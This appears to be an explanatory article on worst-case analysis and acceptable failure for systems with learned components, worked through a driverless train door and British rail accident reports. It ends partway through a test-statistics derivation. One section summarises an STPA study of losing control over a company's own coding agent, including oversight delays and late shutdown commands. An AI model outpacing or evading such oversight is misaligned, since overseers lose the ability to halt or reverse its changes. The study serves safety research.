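# Planning for the worst case in AI systems and designing them to fail acceptably

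## What a worst case is, and what it means to fail acceptably

Planning for the worst case in an AI system means working out the most serious harm a model's mistakes could lead to, then designing the rest of the system so that it loses function in a way people can accept. The practice comes from safety engineering, which is used for aircraft controls, railway signalling and nuclear shutdown systems. It matters for AI because learned models make mistakes that engineers can rarely predict individually. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building software around machine learning, advises designers to treat a model as an unreliable component, assume that any of its predictions may be wrong, and plan accordingly.

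Here, an AI component is a learned model, with its inputs and outputs, that does one job inside a larger system. The system is that component plus the other software, hardware, people and procedures that work with it to produce an effect in the world. People asking whether "the AI failed" can easily confuse the two, and the answer often depends on which one they mean.

### From a wrong output to an injury

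Driverless trains have run on London's Docklands Light Railway since 1987. Suppose that on a similar train, a camera watches each door and a model judges whether the doorway is clear. A passenger steps in late and the model outputs "clear". This is a component error, and nobody has been harmed yet. If the doors then close on the passenger's arm and the controls still release the train, the whole system has failed. The resulting hazard is that the train can move with a person stuck in its door.

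In teaching slides on a hazard analysis method, Thomas (2013) defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions. A loss is a harm such as death, injury, property damage or pollution. Having a passenger stuck in a train door is a hazard, but the passenger may still pull free before the train moves. *Safety*, a textbook chapter, likewise describes a hazard as necessary but not sufficient for an accident. Engineers focus on the hazard because their design can control it, while they can't control whether the passenger is lucky enough to get free.

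The chain of events can also stop much earlier. The train in *Planning for Mistakes* has pressure sensors in its doors, which override the vision model when the doors meet something solid. If the sensors work, the same component error causes a delay of a few seconds.

A worst case is the most severe outcome that analysts judge credible under stated assumptions. Without those assumptions, the term means very little, because somebody can always imagine something worse. If the analysts assume that the train doors' pressure sensors work, the worst case of failing to detect a passenger is perhaps a bruised arm. If they allow for the sensors failing on the same trip, the worst case is a person dragged along the platform.

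One standard way to state such assumptions is to define an operational design domain, the conditions under which an automated system is meant to work. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report on learned models in machines that can hurt people, gives the example of a driving system meant only for freeways, in daylight and good weather. Its worst-case analysis can leave out a snowstorm at night, provided that the car will not drive in one. The committee points out that the part that checks for fog or darkness may itself rely on a learned model, in which case the assumption behind the whole analysis is only as reliable as that model.

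### Why high average accuracy does not bound the worst case

*Planning for Mistakes* imagines an obstacle detector that is right 99.99% of the time and consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. Both facts can hold at once, and a little arithmetic shows why. Divide the passengers into groups, where group *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of all passengers and the detector misses a fraction *eᵢ* of that group. The overall error rate *E* is the weighted sum

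*E* = *p₁e₁* + *p₂e₂* + …

No term in the sum can exceed the total, so the error rate for any one group is at most *E*/*pᵢ*. If *E* is 0.01%, a group that makes up half of all passengers faces an error rate of at most 0.02%. For a group that makes up one passenger in 10,000 (an illustrative share), the bound is 100%, so *E* alone doesn't rule out an error for every passenger in that group.

A commuter who boards twice a day makes 730 boardings a year. If the detector's errors fell at random, she could expect it to miss her about once every 14 years. If the errors all fall on wheelchair users and she uses a wheelchair, she can expect it to miss her at all 730 boardings each year.

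Average accuracy can also change without any change to the model. If the operator opens a stop beside a hospital and wheelchair users become one passenger in 1,000, accuracy drops to 99.9%. The National Academies describe a real counterpart in medicine, where an imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients is used in a hospital that treats, for example, mostly military veterans.

Errors cluster like this because models learn correlations from their training data but can't distinguish which ones reflect a real cause. Image classifiers have mistaken dogs for wolves because of snow in the background, and have missed cows on a beach. A train's detector may reliably detect adults but miss children and unicyclists if its training data included neither.

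Learned models also repeat their mistakes. Most are deterministic once trained, so the same input produces the same mistake every time. This makes it harder to rely on backups, as engineers do with physical parts. When one steel axle on a train breaks, engineers learn little about whether the next one will, so they can multiply small probabilities and trust a design with spares. Suppose a designer fits two door detectors, each of which misses one passenger in 10,000. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same passenger once in 100 million. But models trained on the same data tend to share their mistakes. If both detectors miss the same passengers, such as wheelchair users, the pair still misses one in 10,000, which is no better than one detector alone.

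People can also cause a model's errors deliberately. An attacker might block a train line by putting a sticker on the platform that the train's model always mistakes for an obstacle. The line would stay blocked until the sticker was removed. A model that is 99.99% accurate in testing can be wrong most of the time under attack.

*Planning for Mistakes* calls it "a dangerous path" to reason about model errors as if they were random, with a narrow exception for models that output a confidence score with each prediction. Engineers can calibrate these scores so that predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, which permits some careful probabilistic reasoning. But calibration is an average, so scores that are well calibrated across all passengers may still be badly wrong for wheelchair users.

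### Safe systems from unreliable parts, and the reverse

Reliability and safety are different properties. Ladkin quotes the 1995 definitions by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer. Reliability is the probability that a component performs its intended function satisfactorily for a set time under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from accidents or losses.

*Safety* borrows an example from Leveson to show that reliability and safety are different. A tank holds flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make it more reliable, since it bursts less often, but when it does burst the pressure inside is higher and the explosion is worse. A relief valve that lets gas out above a set pressure doesn't make thin walls any more reliable, but it makes the tank safer by keeping the pressure below the level at which a burst would kill someone.

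The pressure sensor in the train door plays the same role for the camera model. It helps because it responds to force, and a wheelchair that the model fails to see still pushes back against the door. A second camera model would offer much weaker protection, for the reasons above. So a system with an unreliable component can be safe only if another part of the system catches the component's errors and doesn't fail on the same inputs.

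Accidents can also happen when every component works as specified. *Safety* lists three ways this happens: the components interact in a way nobody foresaw, the designers assumed something false, or somebody operates the system outside the conditions it was built for. An invented case on the train combines the first two. The camera model looks for people and the pressure sensor ignores anything thinner than a finger, both as specified, so neither detects a passenger's bag strap.

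### Average case and worst case as engineering cultures

The National Academies committee found that much of the difficulty comes from the different habits of machine-learning researchers and safety engineers. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, says in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) that machine-learning researchers have generally cared about average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially where a mistake could mean hitting a pedestrian or a factory worker. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, adds that safety engineers restrict the conditions of use until they reach the performance they need, while machine-learning researchers try to build models that work everywhere.

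The habit is built into the training procedure. A learning algorithm adjusts a model's parameters to minimise the average loss, a score of how wrong the model is across its training data. The National Academies explain that training tends to reach a low average through better performance on common cases and worse performance on rare ones. The detector's failure to detect wheelchair users is therefore the kind of error that training encourages unless somebody changes the objective.

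The National Academies compared 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with a common requirement for safety-critical systems of one error in a billion. The comparison is rough because the 97.0% comes from a 2019 paper and measures labeling of a fixed set of pictures, where most errors would hurt nobody, while the requirement applies to a working system. But the error rates differ by more than seven orders of magnitude, and a better classifier narrows that gap only slightly.

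The committee wants both model developers and system designers to work on the problem. Developers should divide the operational domain into scenarios and train for lower error rates where a mistake would do more harm, so that a model keeps a verified level of accuracy throughout. System designers should make the whole system meet the required failure rate even though its components cannot. *Safety* puts far more weight on the second task and says that projects often pursue model robustness to the exclusion of wider safety questions. On the first task, the National Academies warn that a single model made robust to every shift in conditions may be extremely conservative and perform poorly. Better models reduce how often the rest of the system has to step in, but they do not remove the need for it, and the committee expects that perception systems built with machine learning "will never be perfect".

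### Ways of failing

If some failures are inevitable, designers have to choose how the system should fail. Engineers have terms for different ways of failing, but they use them loosely. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) reviews the automotive literature, finds that the terms overlap and sometimes contradict each other, and proposes stricter definitions.

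One account of acceptable failure uses the idea of a safe state, in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. A failure is then acceptable if its risk stays below the threshold that people will tolerate. The National Academies say engineers, companies, regulators and the public should settle that threshold together. They also note that it varies with context, so the tolerable risk for an aircraft in commercial service differs from that for the same aircraft in military use.

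Stolte and colleagues assign each combination of faults *f* a value *o*(*f*): 1 if the system stays in a safe state and still does its job, 0 if it stays in a safe state but stops doing its job, and −1 otherwise. When the value is 1, they also compare the performance still available with the nominal performance, which is what a fault-free system should deliver.

| Term | What happens after the fault | An everyday machine |
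|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | The system stays safe and keeps at least its nominal performance | A mains smoke alarm with a backup battery, during a power cut |
| Fail-degraded | The system stays safe and keeps working, below nominal performance | A car in limp-home mode, which continues its trip at reduced speed |
| Fail-safe | The system stops doing its job and moves to a defined condition that is safe | A lift whose brake clamps shut when the power fails |
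| Fail-silent | The system stops producing output | Electronic stability control in a car, which switches itself off |

A system with the value −1 is fail-unsafe. The table gives only the common meaning of fail-silent because Stolte and colleagues decline to define the term. They found no clear distinction in the literature between fail-silent and fail-safe, and they doubt that a system can have no output at all. For example, stability control usually turns on a warning lamp when it shuts down.

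A degraded mode is a planned way of operating with less function or performance after a fault or a loss of confidence. In *Planning for Mistakes*, a train that loses its lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) continues on cameras alone, moving more slowly and keeping farther from obstacles. Sources often use conflicting terms for such behavior. The chapter labels this example "graceful degradation (fail-safe)", whereas Stolte and colleagues would call it fail-degraded.

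For automated vehicles, a minimal risk condition is the stable stopped state that a vehicle seeks when a trip cannot or should not continue, for example at the side of the road. A draft ISO standard that Stolte and colleagues cite treats this condition and a safe state as the same, but an ISO technical report distinguishes them. Stolte and colleagues agree with the report. They define the condition as the state the vehicle's safety mechanisms bring it to, where the remaining risk may still exceed the threshold because a stopped car can be in a dangerous place. In their own worked example of an automated car, they have to presume a proof that the minimal risk condition is safe.

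The labels also depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. The authors show this with electronic steering in which two motors share the work. If motor A develops a fault and its protection cuts its torque to zero, motor A is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B alone can supply all the required torque, and fail-degraded if B can supply only part of it but enough to drive safely. If B can't supply even that much, the car is fail-unsafe, although motor A is still fail-safe.

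Each label holds only for a stated combination of faults. Automotive engineers regularly assume that only one fault occurs at a time, and a steering system that is fail-operational under that assumption may be fail-unsafe when both motors break. To call a whole system fail-safe without qualification, its designers would have to know every combination of faults that can occur, which the authors describe as "challenging to say the least".

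The regimes that Stolte and colleagues define are also difficult to apply to AI components, because they deal with faults and presume that the designers have specified the system sufficiently and taken full account of the technology's limits. A camera model can overlook a wheelchair user because of how it was trained, even though no part is broken. The definition of a safe state still applies to that case, but Stolte and colleagues leave extending the regimes to future work. Engineers can borrow the vocabulary by treating a wrong output, or a loss of confidence in the model, as a fault. They then need to work out which wrong outputs to expect, because a learned model does not come with a list of them.

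## Listing the ways an AI component and its system can fail

Engineers use decades-old methods, standard in avionics, medical devices and nuclear power, to list a model's wrong outputs and the harm they could do. When analysts apply four of these methods to the door of the driverless train, each identifies some dangers that the others tend to leave out.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list a system's components and the ways each one can fail, then trace how each failure would affect the rest of the system and what harm it could do. *Planning for Mistakes* describes FMEA as well suited to learned models, because analysts can assume that the model will be wrong and concentrate on what happens next. The camera model at the train door can make two basic errors, and each gets a row. The severity scores run from 1 to 10 and are illustrative.

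| Failure mode | Effect on the system | Possible causes | How the system could notice | Action | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model misses a person in the doorway | The doors close on the person | A wheelchair or other sight that was rare in training; glare | The doors meet resistance | Fit a pressure sensor that overrides the model | 9 |
| The model reports a person in an empty doorway | The train cannot leave | A shadow; a sticker on the platform | The doorway stays "occupied" for minutes | Let a remote operator override the model | 3 |

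Both actions come from *Planning for Mistakes*. The second creates a new danger, because an operator who overrides a correct warning can close the doors on somebody. The analysts could add a row for the operator's mistake, but the table would not link it to the row for the failure that made the override necessary.

"Wrong" is also too coarse a description for many models. An email assistant's suggestion can be off topic, offensive or slow to arrive, with different consequences each time. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, offer six questions that bring out finer failure modes:

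- How likely is the model to give an acceptable output?
- Do its unacceptable outputs share a persistent pattern, as they do if it keeps missing wheelchair users?
- How much does its output vary when the same input comes twice?
- How much does its output change when the input changes slightly?
- How does it handle uncertain inputs and report its own confidence?
- Does its performance decline gently near the edge of its design domain?

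The fourth question adds a row for the train door. A moving shadow could make the model alternate between "clear" and "occupied", so the doors keep opening and closing. Larwood and his co-authors work through a similar problem with a fictional assistant that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. If the recommended order keeps changing, a controller may not make sense of it in time. She may then ignore the assistant, or follow it without understanding it, even if each recommendation was reasonable when it appeared.

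### Hazard and operability study

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) helps analysts think of failure modes they would otherwise overlook. They combine a component or its output with each word on a fixed list of guidewords and ask what the combination could mean. The standard list includes "no", "more", "part of" and "late". Some researchers have suggested five more for machine learning: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable". Analysts can apply the same words to the training data. The table gives possible answers for the train door.

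| Guideword | The detector's output | Its training data |
|---|---|---|
| No | It reports nobody while a passenger stands in the doorway | No picture shows a wheelchair user |
| More | It counts people waiting on the platform as people in the doorway | Empty doorways far outnumber occupied ones |
| Part of | It detects a passenger's body but not her trailing coat | The labels outline people without their coats and bags |
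| Late | It reports a passenger after the doors have started to close | The pictures predate a change of door design |
| Wrong | It takes a passenger for a poster | Somebody labelled an occupied doorway as empty |
| Invalid | It judges a frozen picture from the previous station | Some pictures come from another kind of train |
| Incomplete | It gives no answer for one of the doors | One door's camera supplied no pictures |
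| Perturbed | It changes its answer when rain hits the lens | An attacker has altered some pictures |
| Incapable | It cannot judge a doorway in the dark | The pictures are too blurred to show a bag strap |

The right-hand column gives developers something to check before the train runs. For example, they can count the wheelchair users in the model's training data, even though they can't predict which wheelchair user it will miss. *Planning for Mistakes* suggests applying the guidewords to the training pipeline and the monitoring system as well.

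Some combinations don't make sense. For example, "reverse" is a standard guideword, but it is hard to say what the reverse of detecting an obstacle would be. For other combinations, the entry depends on what the analysts imagine. A team that doesn't think of a coat, for instance, will write something else beside "part of".

### Fault tree analysis

Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from the harm back to its causes. The analysts start with one failure of the whole system, in this case "passenger trapped", and ask which events would cause it. They join events with an AND gate if all of them must happen, or with an OR gate if any one is enough. They stop at basic events, which they do not break down further. *Planning for Mistakes* recommends treating a model's error as a basic event, because engineers can rarely say exactly what caused it.

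In words, the chapter's example gives this tree for the train door:

- The door traps a passenger if a person is in the doorway AND the door's protection fails.
- The protection fails if an operator has overridden it OR the camera side and the pressure side both fail.
- The camera side fails if the model is wrong OR the camera is defective OR the light is too poor.
- The pressure side fails if the sensor is defective OR the software that reads it has crashed.

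Let *P* stand for a person in the doorway, *O* for the override, *M* for a model error, *C* for a defective camera, *L* for poor light, *S* for a defective pressure sensor and *W* for crashed software. The whole tree is then

*P* AND [*O* OR ((*M* OR *C* OR *L*) AND (*S* OR *W*))]

A cut set is a set of basic events that together produce the failure. It is minimal if taking away any one of its events would prevent the failure. Multiplying out the formula, as in ordinary algebra, gives seven minimal cut sets:

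- *P* + *O*
- *P* + *M* + *S*, *P* + *C* + *S* and *P* + *L* + *S*
- *P* + *M* + *W*, *P* + *C* + *W* and *P* + *L* + *W*

Designers can use this list to see what a change would achieve before estimating the events' probabilities. Suppose they add a second pressure sensor and read it with the same software. Both sensors must now fail, so *S* becomes *S₁* + *S₂*, and the three sets that contained *S* grow from three events to four. The three sets that contain *W* do not change, because a crash stops the software from reading either sensor.

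*Planning for Mistakes* deals with the crash by changing a default: if the software that reads the sensor stops responding, the doors do not close. The crash then delays the train but can no longer contribute to trapping anybody. This removes *W* from the tree and eliminates the three cut sets that contain it.

Four sets remain, and the shortest is *P* + *O*. It exists because of the override recommended in the FMEA table for false alarms. The designers could lengthen it by making the operator look at a live picture of the door before the override takes effect. A third event, the operator failing to see the passenger, would then have to occur.

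Counting events this way assumes they have separate causes. If ice can jam both pressure sensors, one event replaces *S₁* and *S₂*, and the set shrinks back to three events. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, the failure of several supposedly separate parts for one shared reason.

### System-theoretic process analysis

The tree has no branch for an incident on the Docklands Light Railway itself. *Report 12/2017 Bank* (2017), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes how a train door at Bank station closed on part of a coat worn by a passenger on the platform. She could not pull it free, and she had only partly taken it off when the departing train dragged it from her. She was distressed but unhurt. The incident had two causes, neither of them a broken part. The piece of coat in the door was too small for the obstacle detection system to detect, and the design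 of the doors' rubber edges meant she would have had to pull hard to release it.

Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for accidents like this one. They start with the losses they want to prevent, such as injury to a passenger, and then name the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that the train moves while a door is holding a person or her clothing. The corresponding constraint is that the train must not move while a door is holding either.

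Next they draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback they receive. The slides in *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* show one for a train door. The controller can start or stop opening the door, and start or stop closing it. It receives feedback about the door's position and any obstruction, along with information about the train's motion, its alignment with the platform, and emergencies. It uses these inputs to form a process model, which is its internal picture of the train's state.

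In the slides, the process model has four possible values for the door's position (including "unknown") and three for each of the other four variables. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324 situations in which the controller could give a command. Analysts can dismiss many of them quickly, but to work through the grid they must also consider awkward ones, such as an evacuation while the train is not aligned with a platform.

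A command that is safe in one situation can be unsafe in another, so the analysts check each command for four types of unsafe control action.

| Type | Example for the command "close the door" |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command causes a hazard | The train leaves with the door open |
| Giving the command causes a hazard | The door closes while a person is in the doorway |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The door closes again just after reopening, as somebody steps out |
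| The command stops too soon or continues too long | The motor keeps pushing after the door meets an arm |

The example in the third row resembles a real accident. According to *Serious accident at Clapham South tube station*, the doors on a London Underground train reopened after one set met an obstruction. A passenger who had just boarded found the standing space uncomfortable and stepped back onto the platform. When the doors closed again, they caught the edge of her coat, and the train dragged her. Reopening for an obstruction is a safety feature, but here it gave her a chance to step off just before the doors closed again.

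The last step is to work out loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action or a hazard could come about. Take the hazard that the train moves while a door is holding a coat. Analysts can look for four kinds of scenario:

- The controller has correct feedback but gives the wrong command, perhaps because its rules put the timetable first.
- The controller gives the wrong command because its feedback is missing, late or wrong.
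- The controller correctly tells the train to stay put, but the command never reaches the brakes.
- The brakes receive the command and engage, but the train slides on a wet slope.

The incident at Bank fits the second description. The obstacle detection reported nothing, and the train departed as though this meant nobody was caught.

Other trains have the same gap between what the sensors measure and what people take them to mean. *Passengers trapped in doors and dragged in north London*, which covers three accidents in June 2022, describes doors that reopen for objects at least 30 mm thick but may not detect a finger, a walking stick or a bag strap. The rail industry's standard explains that, because of such limits, drivers need to check the cameras and monitors as well as the interlock, the circuit that shows when the doors have closed and locked. The evidence in RAIB's *Passenger trapped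 in doors and dragged at Wood Street station, north-east London* suggests that the driver relied on the interlock to tell whether it was safe to start. Passengers can be wrong about the doors too. Research that RAIB cites found that some people think they can reopen closing train doors by putting a hand between them, as they would with a lift.

STPA treats people as controllers, so the analysts also give the driver a process model and look for ways it could be wrong. They then ask how each constraint would hold without a driver. On a driverless train, someone or something else has to look along the platform after the doors have closed, and a camera model trained only to detect people in doorways would not be enough.

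*Safety Analysis and Design Improvement* (2025), a thesis that applied STPA to planned automation on Japan's Tokaido Shinkansen, found a related danger before the new system entered service. In one scenario, the train departs while a passenger is standing undetected between its doors and the platform doors. The thesis presents this as the kind of hazard that analysts may overlook if they consider only failures.

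### STPA and loss of control over a coding agent

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used STPA to model a much less familiar system, an AI company that lets its own coding agent (a language model that writes and runs software) change the company's code and infrastructure. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt such changes in time to prevent serious harm.

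The authors first considered FMEA, HAZOP and fault trees but decided against them. A fault tree starts from a clear failure, but people might lose control gradually, through many small changes that nobody would call a failure. HAZOP assumes a process with well-defined steps and a clear purpose, which the authors judged a poor fit for adversarial behavior.

The three controllers in their control structure are a safety and security oversight team, the company's software engineers, and the agent. The oversight team controls the engineers and the agent, the engineers direct the agent, and the agent changes the code. The analysis lists eight hazards, derived from six possible losses. One of them, H-4, is that the safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model in use. The corresponding constraint requires safeguards and oversight to match or exceed those capabilities at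 all times. If they fall short, a backup constraint requires the system to detect the mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to work that the existing ones can cover.

The analysis then turns to commands, such as the oversight team's command to kill a running copy of the agent. One unsafe control action is giving this command too late, after the agent has produced harmful outputs. This can happen even if everyone on the team makes the right decision, because the company's approval procedure may be slow or an alert may sit in a queue. Where public documents from AI companies specify a delay, it is about 30 minutes from the end of an interaction to human review. At an illustrative rate of one change a minute, an agent could make another 30 changes before anybody looked.

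Neither a more accurate monitor nor a better-behaved model would remove this problem, since a better-behaved model might still make an honest mistake quickly. The paper's constraints for a related hazard require the system to slow the agent down, or hold back its outputs, until oversight can keep up.

Carlucci and colleagues built their scenario from public documents, without access to any company's operational data. They therefore don't claim that these hazards occur in practice, and they don't rank them, because estimates of severity and likelihood would seem more precise than they are. Their results are best read as a list of things for companies to check. For example, a company could fairly easily compare its own review delay with the speed of its agents.

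### What each method tends to miss

The methods differ mainly in what the analysts must write down first. An FMEA requires a list of components. Its table shows what happens when one component fails but leaves out combinations, such as an operator overriding a correct warning. HAZOP produces more failure modes per component but has the same difficulty with combinations.

A fault tree handles combinations of failures well, but it covers only the outcome at the top. An analyst who starts from "passenger trapped" will not discover that a false alarm can strand a train. Analysts can also assume that a part is safe because it is working. *Planning for Mistakes* advises them to include broken assumptions about the environment as events, so an analyst could add "object too thin to detect" to the pressure side of the tree. The tree would then show that the pressure sensor offers no protection against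 a coat, however many copies of it the designers install, but only if the analyst had thought of thin objects.

STPA draws attention to interactions and timing, but it too depends on which variables the analysts choose. The process model in the train-door slides records whether a person is in the doorway but has no value for a coat. An analyst could go through all 324 situations without considering a coat, and would find that case only by asking how "no person in the doorway" could be true but misleading. STPA also takes a lot of work and doesn't rank scenarios by importance.

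Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects more strongly to FMEA and fault trees, arguing that they are unsuitable for AI-based systems. Engineers developed them for hardware with measurable rates of random failure, whereas software fails systematically because of its design. FMEA also focuses on defects in individual components, so it misses harms that emerge from the system as a whole.

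The point about randomness is a good reason not to multiply failure rates for learned models as one would for steel axles, but a weaker reason not to use the methods to list failures. An analyst can write the row for a missed passenger, or find that the override appears in the shortest cut set, without knowing any failure rate. Khlaaf's point about components is harder to answer, as the coat at Bank illustrates. It supports using FMEA for the model's errors and a system-level method for everything around the model. Khlaaf also wants analysts to define the operational design domain first, because a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to list all their risks.

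### Whether a list can be complete

None of these methods guarantees that analysts will find every danger, as *Planning for Mistakes* acknowledges. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that this problem is inherent in safety analysis. Nobody can verify before deployment that an analysis has identified every failure that could cause harm, because some failures come to light only through accidents, often years later. Companies also tend to keep their accident records private, so other analysts can't learn from them.

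The results also depend on the analysts. Siddique writes that five experienced engineers who analyze the same system will build five different fault trees, though this is an illustration, not an experimental result. Carlucci and colleagues similarly describe their own work as one defensible application of each method. They argue that the methods still depend on analysts' judgments but make those judgments open to inspection.

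*Planning for Mistakes* replies that a structured best effort is still better than no analysis or unstructured brainstorming. The chapter doesn't support this with an experiment, and a fair test would be difficult because nobody has a complete list of hazards to score the two groups against. The main argument for structure is that other people can check the analysis. If a brainstorming team doesn't mention what happens when the door closes too late, no reader can tell whether the team considered it. An STPA table has a cell for that case, so a reader can see that it was left empty. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023) tries to extend this advantage to loss scenarios by giving them a formal structure, so that reviewers can find gaps and the results depend less on who does the analysis. Even a proof that the scenarios cover every case would hold only for the controllers and variables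 that the analysts included.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, doubt that incomplete lists are the main problem. They conclude from past disasters that people often knew about the hazards beforehand but did not act on them. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, for example, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the shuttle's rubber seals could fail, but the organization did not use that knowledge.

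British railway accidents offer some support for this view. RAIB's account of the Wood Street accident lists earlier cases of passengers dragged by trains, including one whose wrist was caught in a door at Newcastle in 2013. The accident at Bank, where a coat was caught, followed in 2017. In February 2023, according to *Trap and drag accidents at Archway and Chalk Farm stations* (2024), a Northern line train caught another passenger's coat and dragged them about 2 meters along the platform. The hazard had been familiar for a decade. The rail regulator ORR has published a recommendation that London Underground record such accidents faster and reassess how much protection it assumes from door sensors and from drivers noticing trapped passengers. Someone therefore needs to revisit a list when accidents contradict its assumptions, because adding entries would not correct those assumptions.

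### Language models as hazard analysts

Because these methods take so much work, engineers have started to give some of it to language models. The models quickly write plausible hazard descriptions, but the quality of the descriptions varies. Siddique collects several earlier results. Diemert and Weber found that 64% of a model's responses in hazard analysis contained useful information. Charalampidou and colleagues found that an expert needed to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA. Qi and colleagues tested four models on HAZOP and found that only 19% to 37% of the scenarios made sense. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA on their own and found weaknesses in both.

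*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, on nine newer language models including GPT-5.5. The test used 3,000 cases from real car projects, all concerning a vehicle that produces drive force when it shouldn't. Certified engineers had described the hazard in each case and rated its risk under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. The models received the driving situation and had to do the same. Another language model scored their hazard descriptions against the engineers', and its scores agreed closely with those of human experts on a sample of 180.

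With three worked examples in the prompt, every model scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. No model scored above 0.200 for reconstructing the chain of events that leads to the accident. The models often left out details that affect the danger, such as a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility. In one case, the engineers described a car on a downhill road that hits a vehicle 33 meters ahead, while the model described a car on a straight road that hits the vehicle in front. Some of the low scores may be unfair, because the paper's summary of that case does not mention a slope. But the generic description is still a weakness, because the slope and the distance help determine whether the driver can stop in time.

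The models did worse at rating risk. ISO 26262 combines severity, exposure and controllability (whether people can still avoid the harm) into an overall rating, which runs from QM, where ordinary quality management is enough, through A to D, the most demanding. The best model scored 0.261 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare ratings the same weight as common ones. A few simple rules, such as judging severity by the difference in speed, scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

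When asked to write out their reasoning, the models wrongly gave a QM rating to 41.0% of the cases whose true rating was A, B or C, up from 14.9%. An engineer who trusted those ratings would apply no special safety requirements to hazards that need them. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models are better suited to exploring hazards and helping with documentation than to assessing risk on their own. Their evidence covers one type of malfunction, so the results may differ for others.

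Some errors come from the tool around the model. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, point out that engineers use AI safety-analysis tools on other systems but not on the tools themselves. They applied STPA to their own tool and found that such a tool can cite safety standards that don't exist, write constraints too vague to test ("the system should be safe"), and fail to record which prompt produced which result. Their version creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't omit one without explanation. But if the model leaves a controller off the list, the tool creates no slots for that controller.

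Giving the model 21 rules raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 on 20 test prompts designed to provoke unsafe behavior. The rules included one against fabrication and one that requires measurable constraints. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest did not improve the score.

Even a good draft from a model can make the human analyst worse at finding hazards. Siddique calls this the competence shadow and describes four ways it can happen. The draft frames what counts as a hazard, so the analyst thinks of fewer hazards of other kinds. She spends her time checking what the model wrote instead of looking for what it missed. She doubts her own ideas when the model didn't have them. And her managers, having seen a draft appear in minutes, give her less time.

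Siddique argues that these effects multiply. As an illustration, suppose that an engineer working alone would find 70% of the hazards and a model would independently find 50%. If they work separately and combine their lists, they miss 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of the hazards and find 85%. Now suppose that the engineer starts from the model's draft, and that each of the four effects reduces what she finds by a fifth. She now finds 0.7 × 0.8⁴, or about 29%, of the hazards herself. Together they find 1 − (0.5 × 0.71), or about 64%, which is less than the 70% she would have found without the model.

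The size of these effects in safety work is uncertain. Siddique estimates that engineers who review a model's draft spend 60% to 70% of their effort on verification. The most direct evidence Siddique cites is from consulting, not safety work. In a field experiment with 758 consultants, AI assistance reduced performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the AI's abilities. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to generate candidate loss scenarios for their own study, and they warn that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

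A simple precaution is for the engineer to write her own list before asking the model what is missing, which is one of the arrangements Siddique recommends considering. She may still dismiss her own ideas too easily when the model's output contradicts them, but its draft can't limit what she thinks of at the start. For the train door, the engineer should think about coats, straps and wheelchairs before she reads any of the model's rows.

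## Estimating how likely and how severe the worst cases are

After listing the hazards, analysts usually decide which ones deserve the most protection by comparing their risk, which combines how severe the harm would be with how likely it is. With a learned component, severity is generally easier to judge than likelihood because it depends mostly on the machinery around the model. A train that drags a passenger along a platform injures her just as badly whether the camera model missed her because of glare or because of her wheelchair. To judge likelihood, analysts need to know how often the model will be wrong in service, and they have few good ways of finding out.

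### Rating severity and likelihood

Some analysts rate likelihood and severity on coarse scales. In an example from Khlaaf, a language model's biased outputs harm some groups more than others. Khlaaf rates the severity of this hazard as "critical", partly because several people could suffer physical or mental injuries, and its likelihood as "occasional", meaning between one in 1,000 and one in 10. That range spans a factor of 100, which is good enough for sorting hazards into rough groups but not for showing that a design is safe.

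Civil aviation regulators set a maximum likelihood for each level of severity, and the limit is lower when the credible worst case is more severe. A minor failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, may occur up to once in 1,000 flight hours (Pai, 2025, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*). *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains the limit for catastrophic failures, which would prevent the aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. Regulators expect no such failure in the whole operational life of all aircraft of one type, which is 100 million to a billion flights. At about 90 minutes per flight, that allows roughly one failure in a billion hours.

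### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose that a train operator tests its door detector on *n* boardings and the detector misses nobody. If the true miss rate is *p* and the boardings are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

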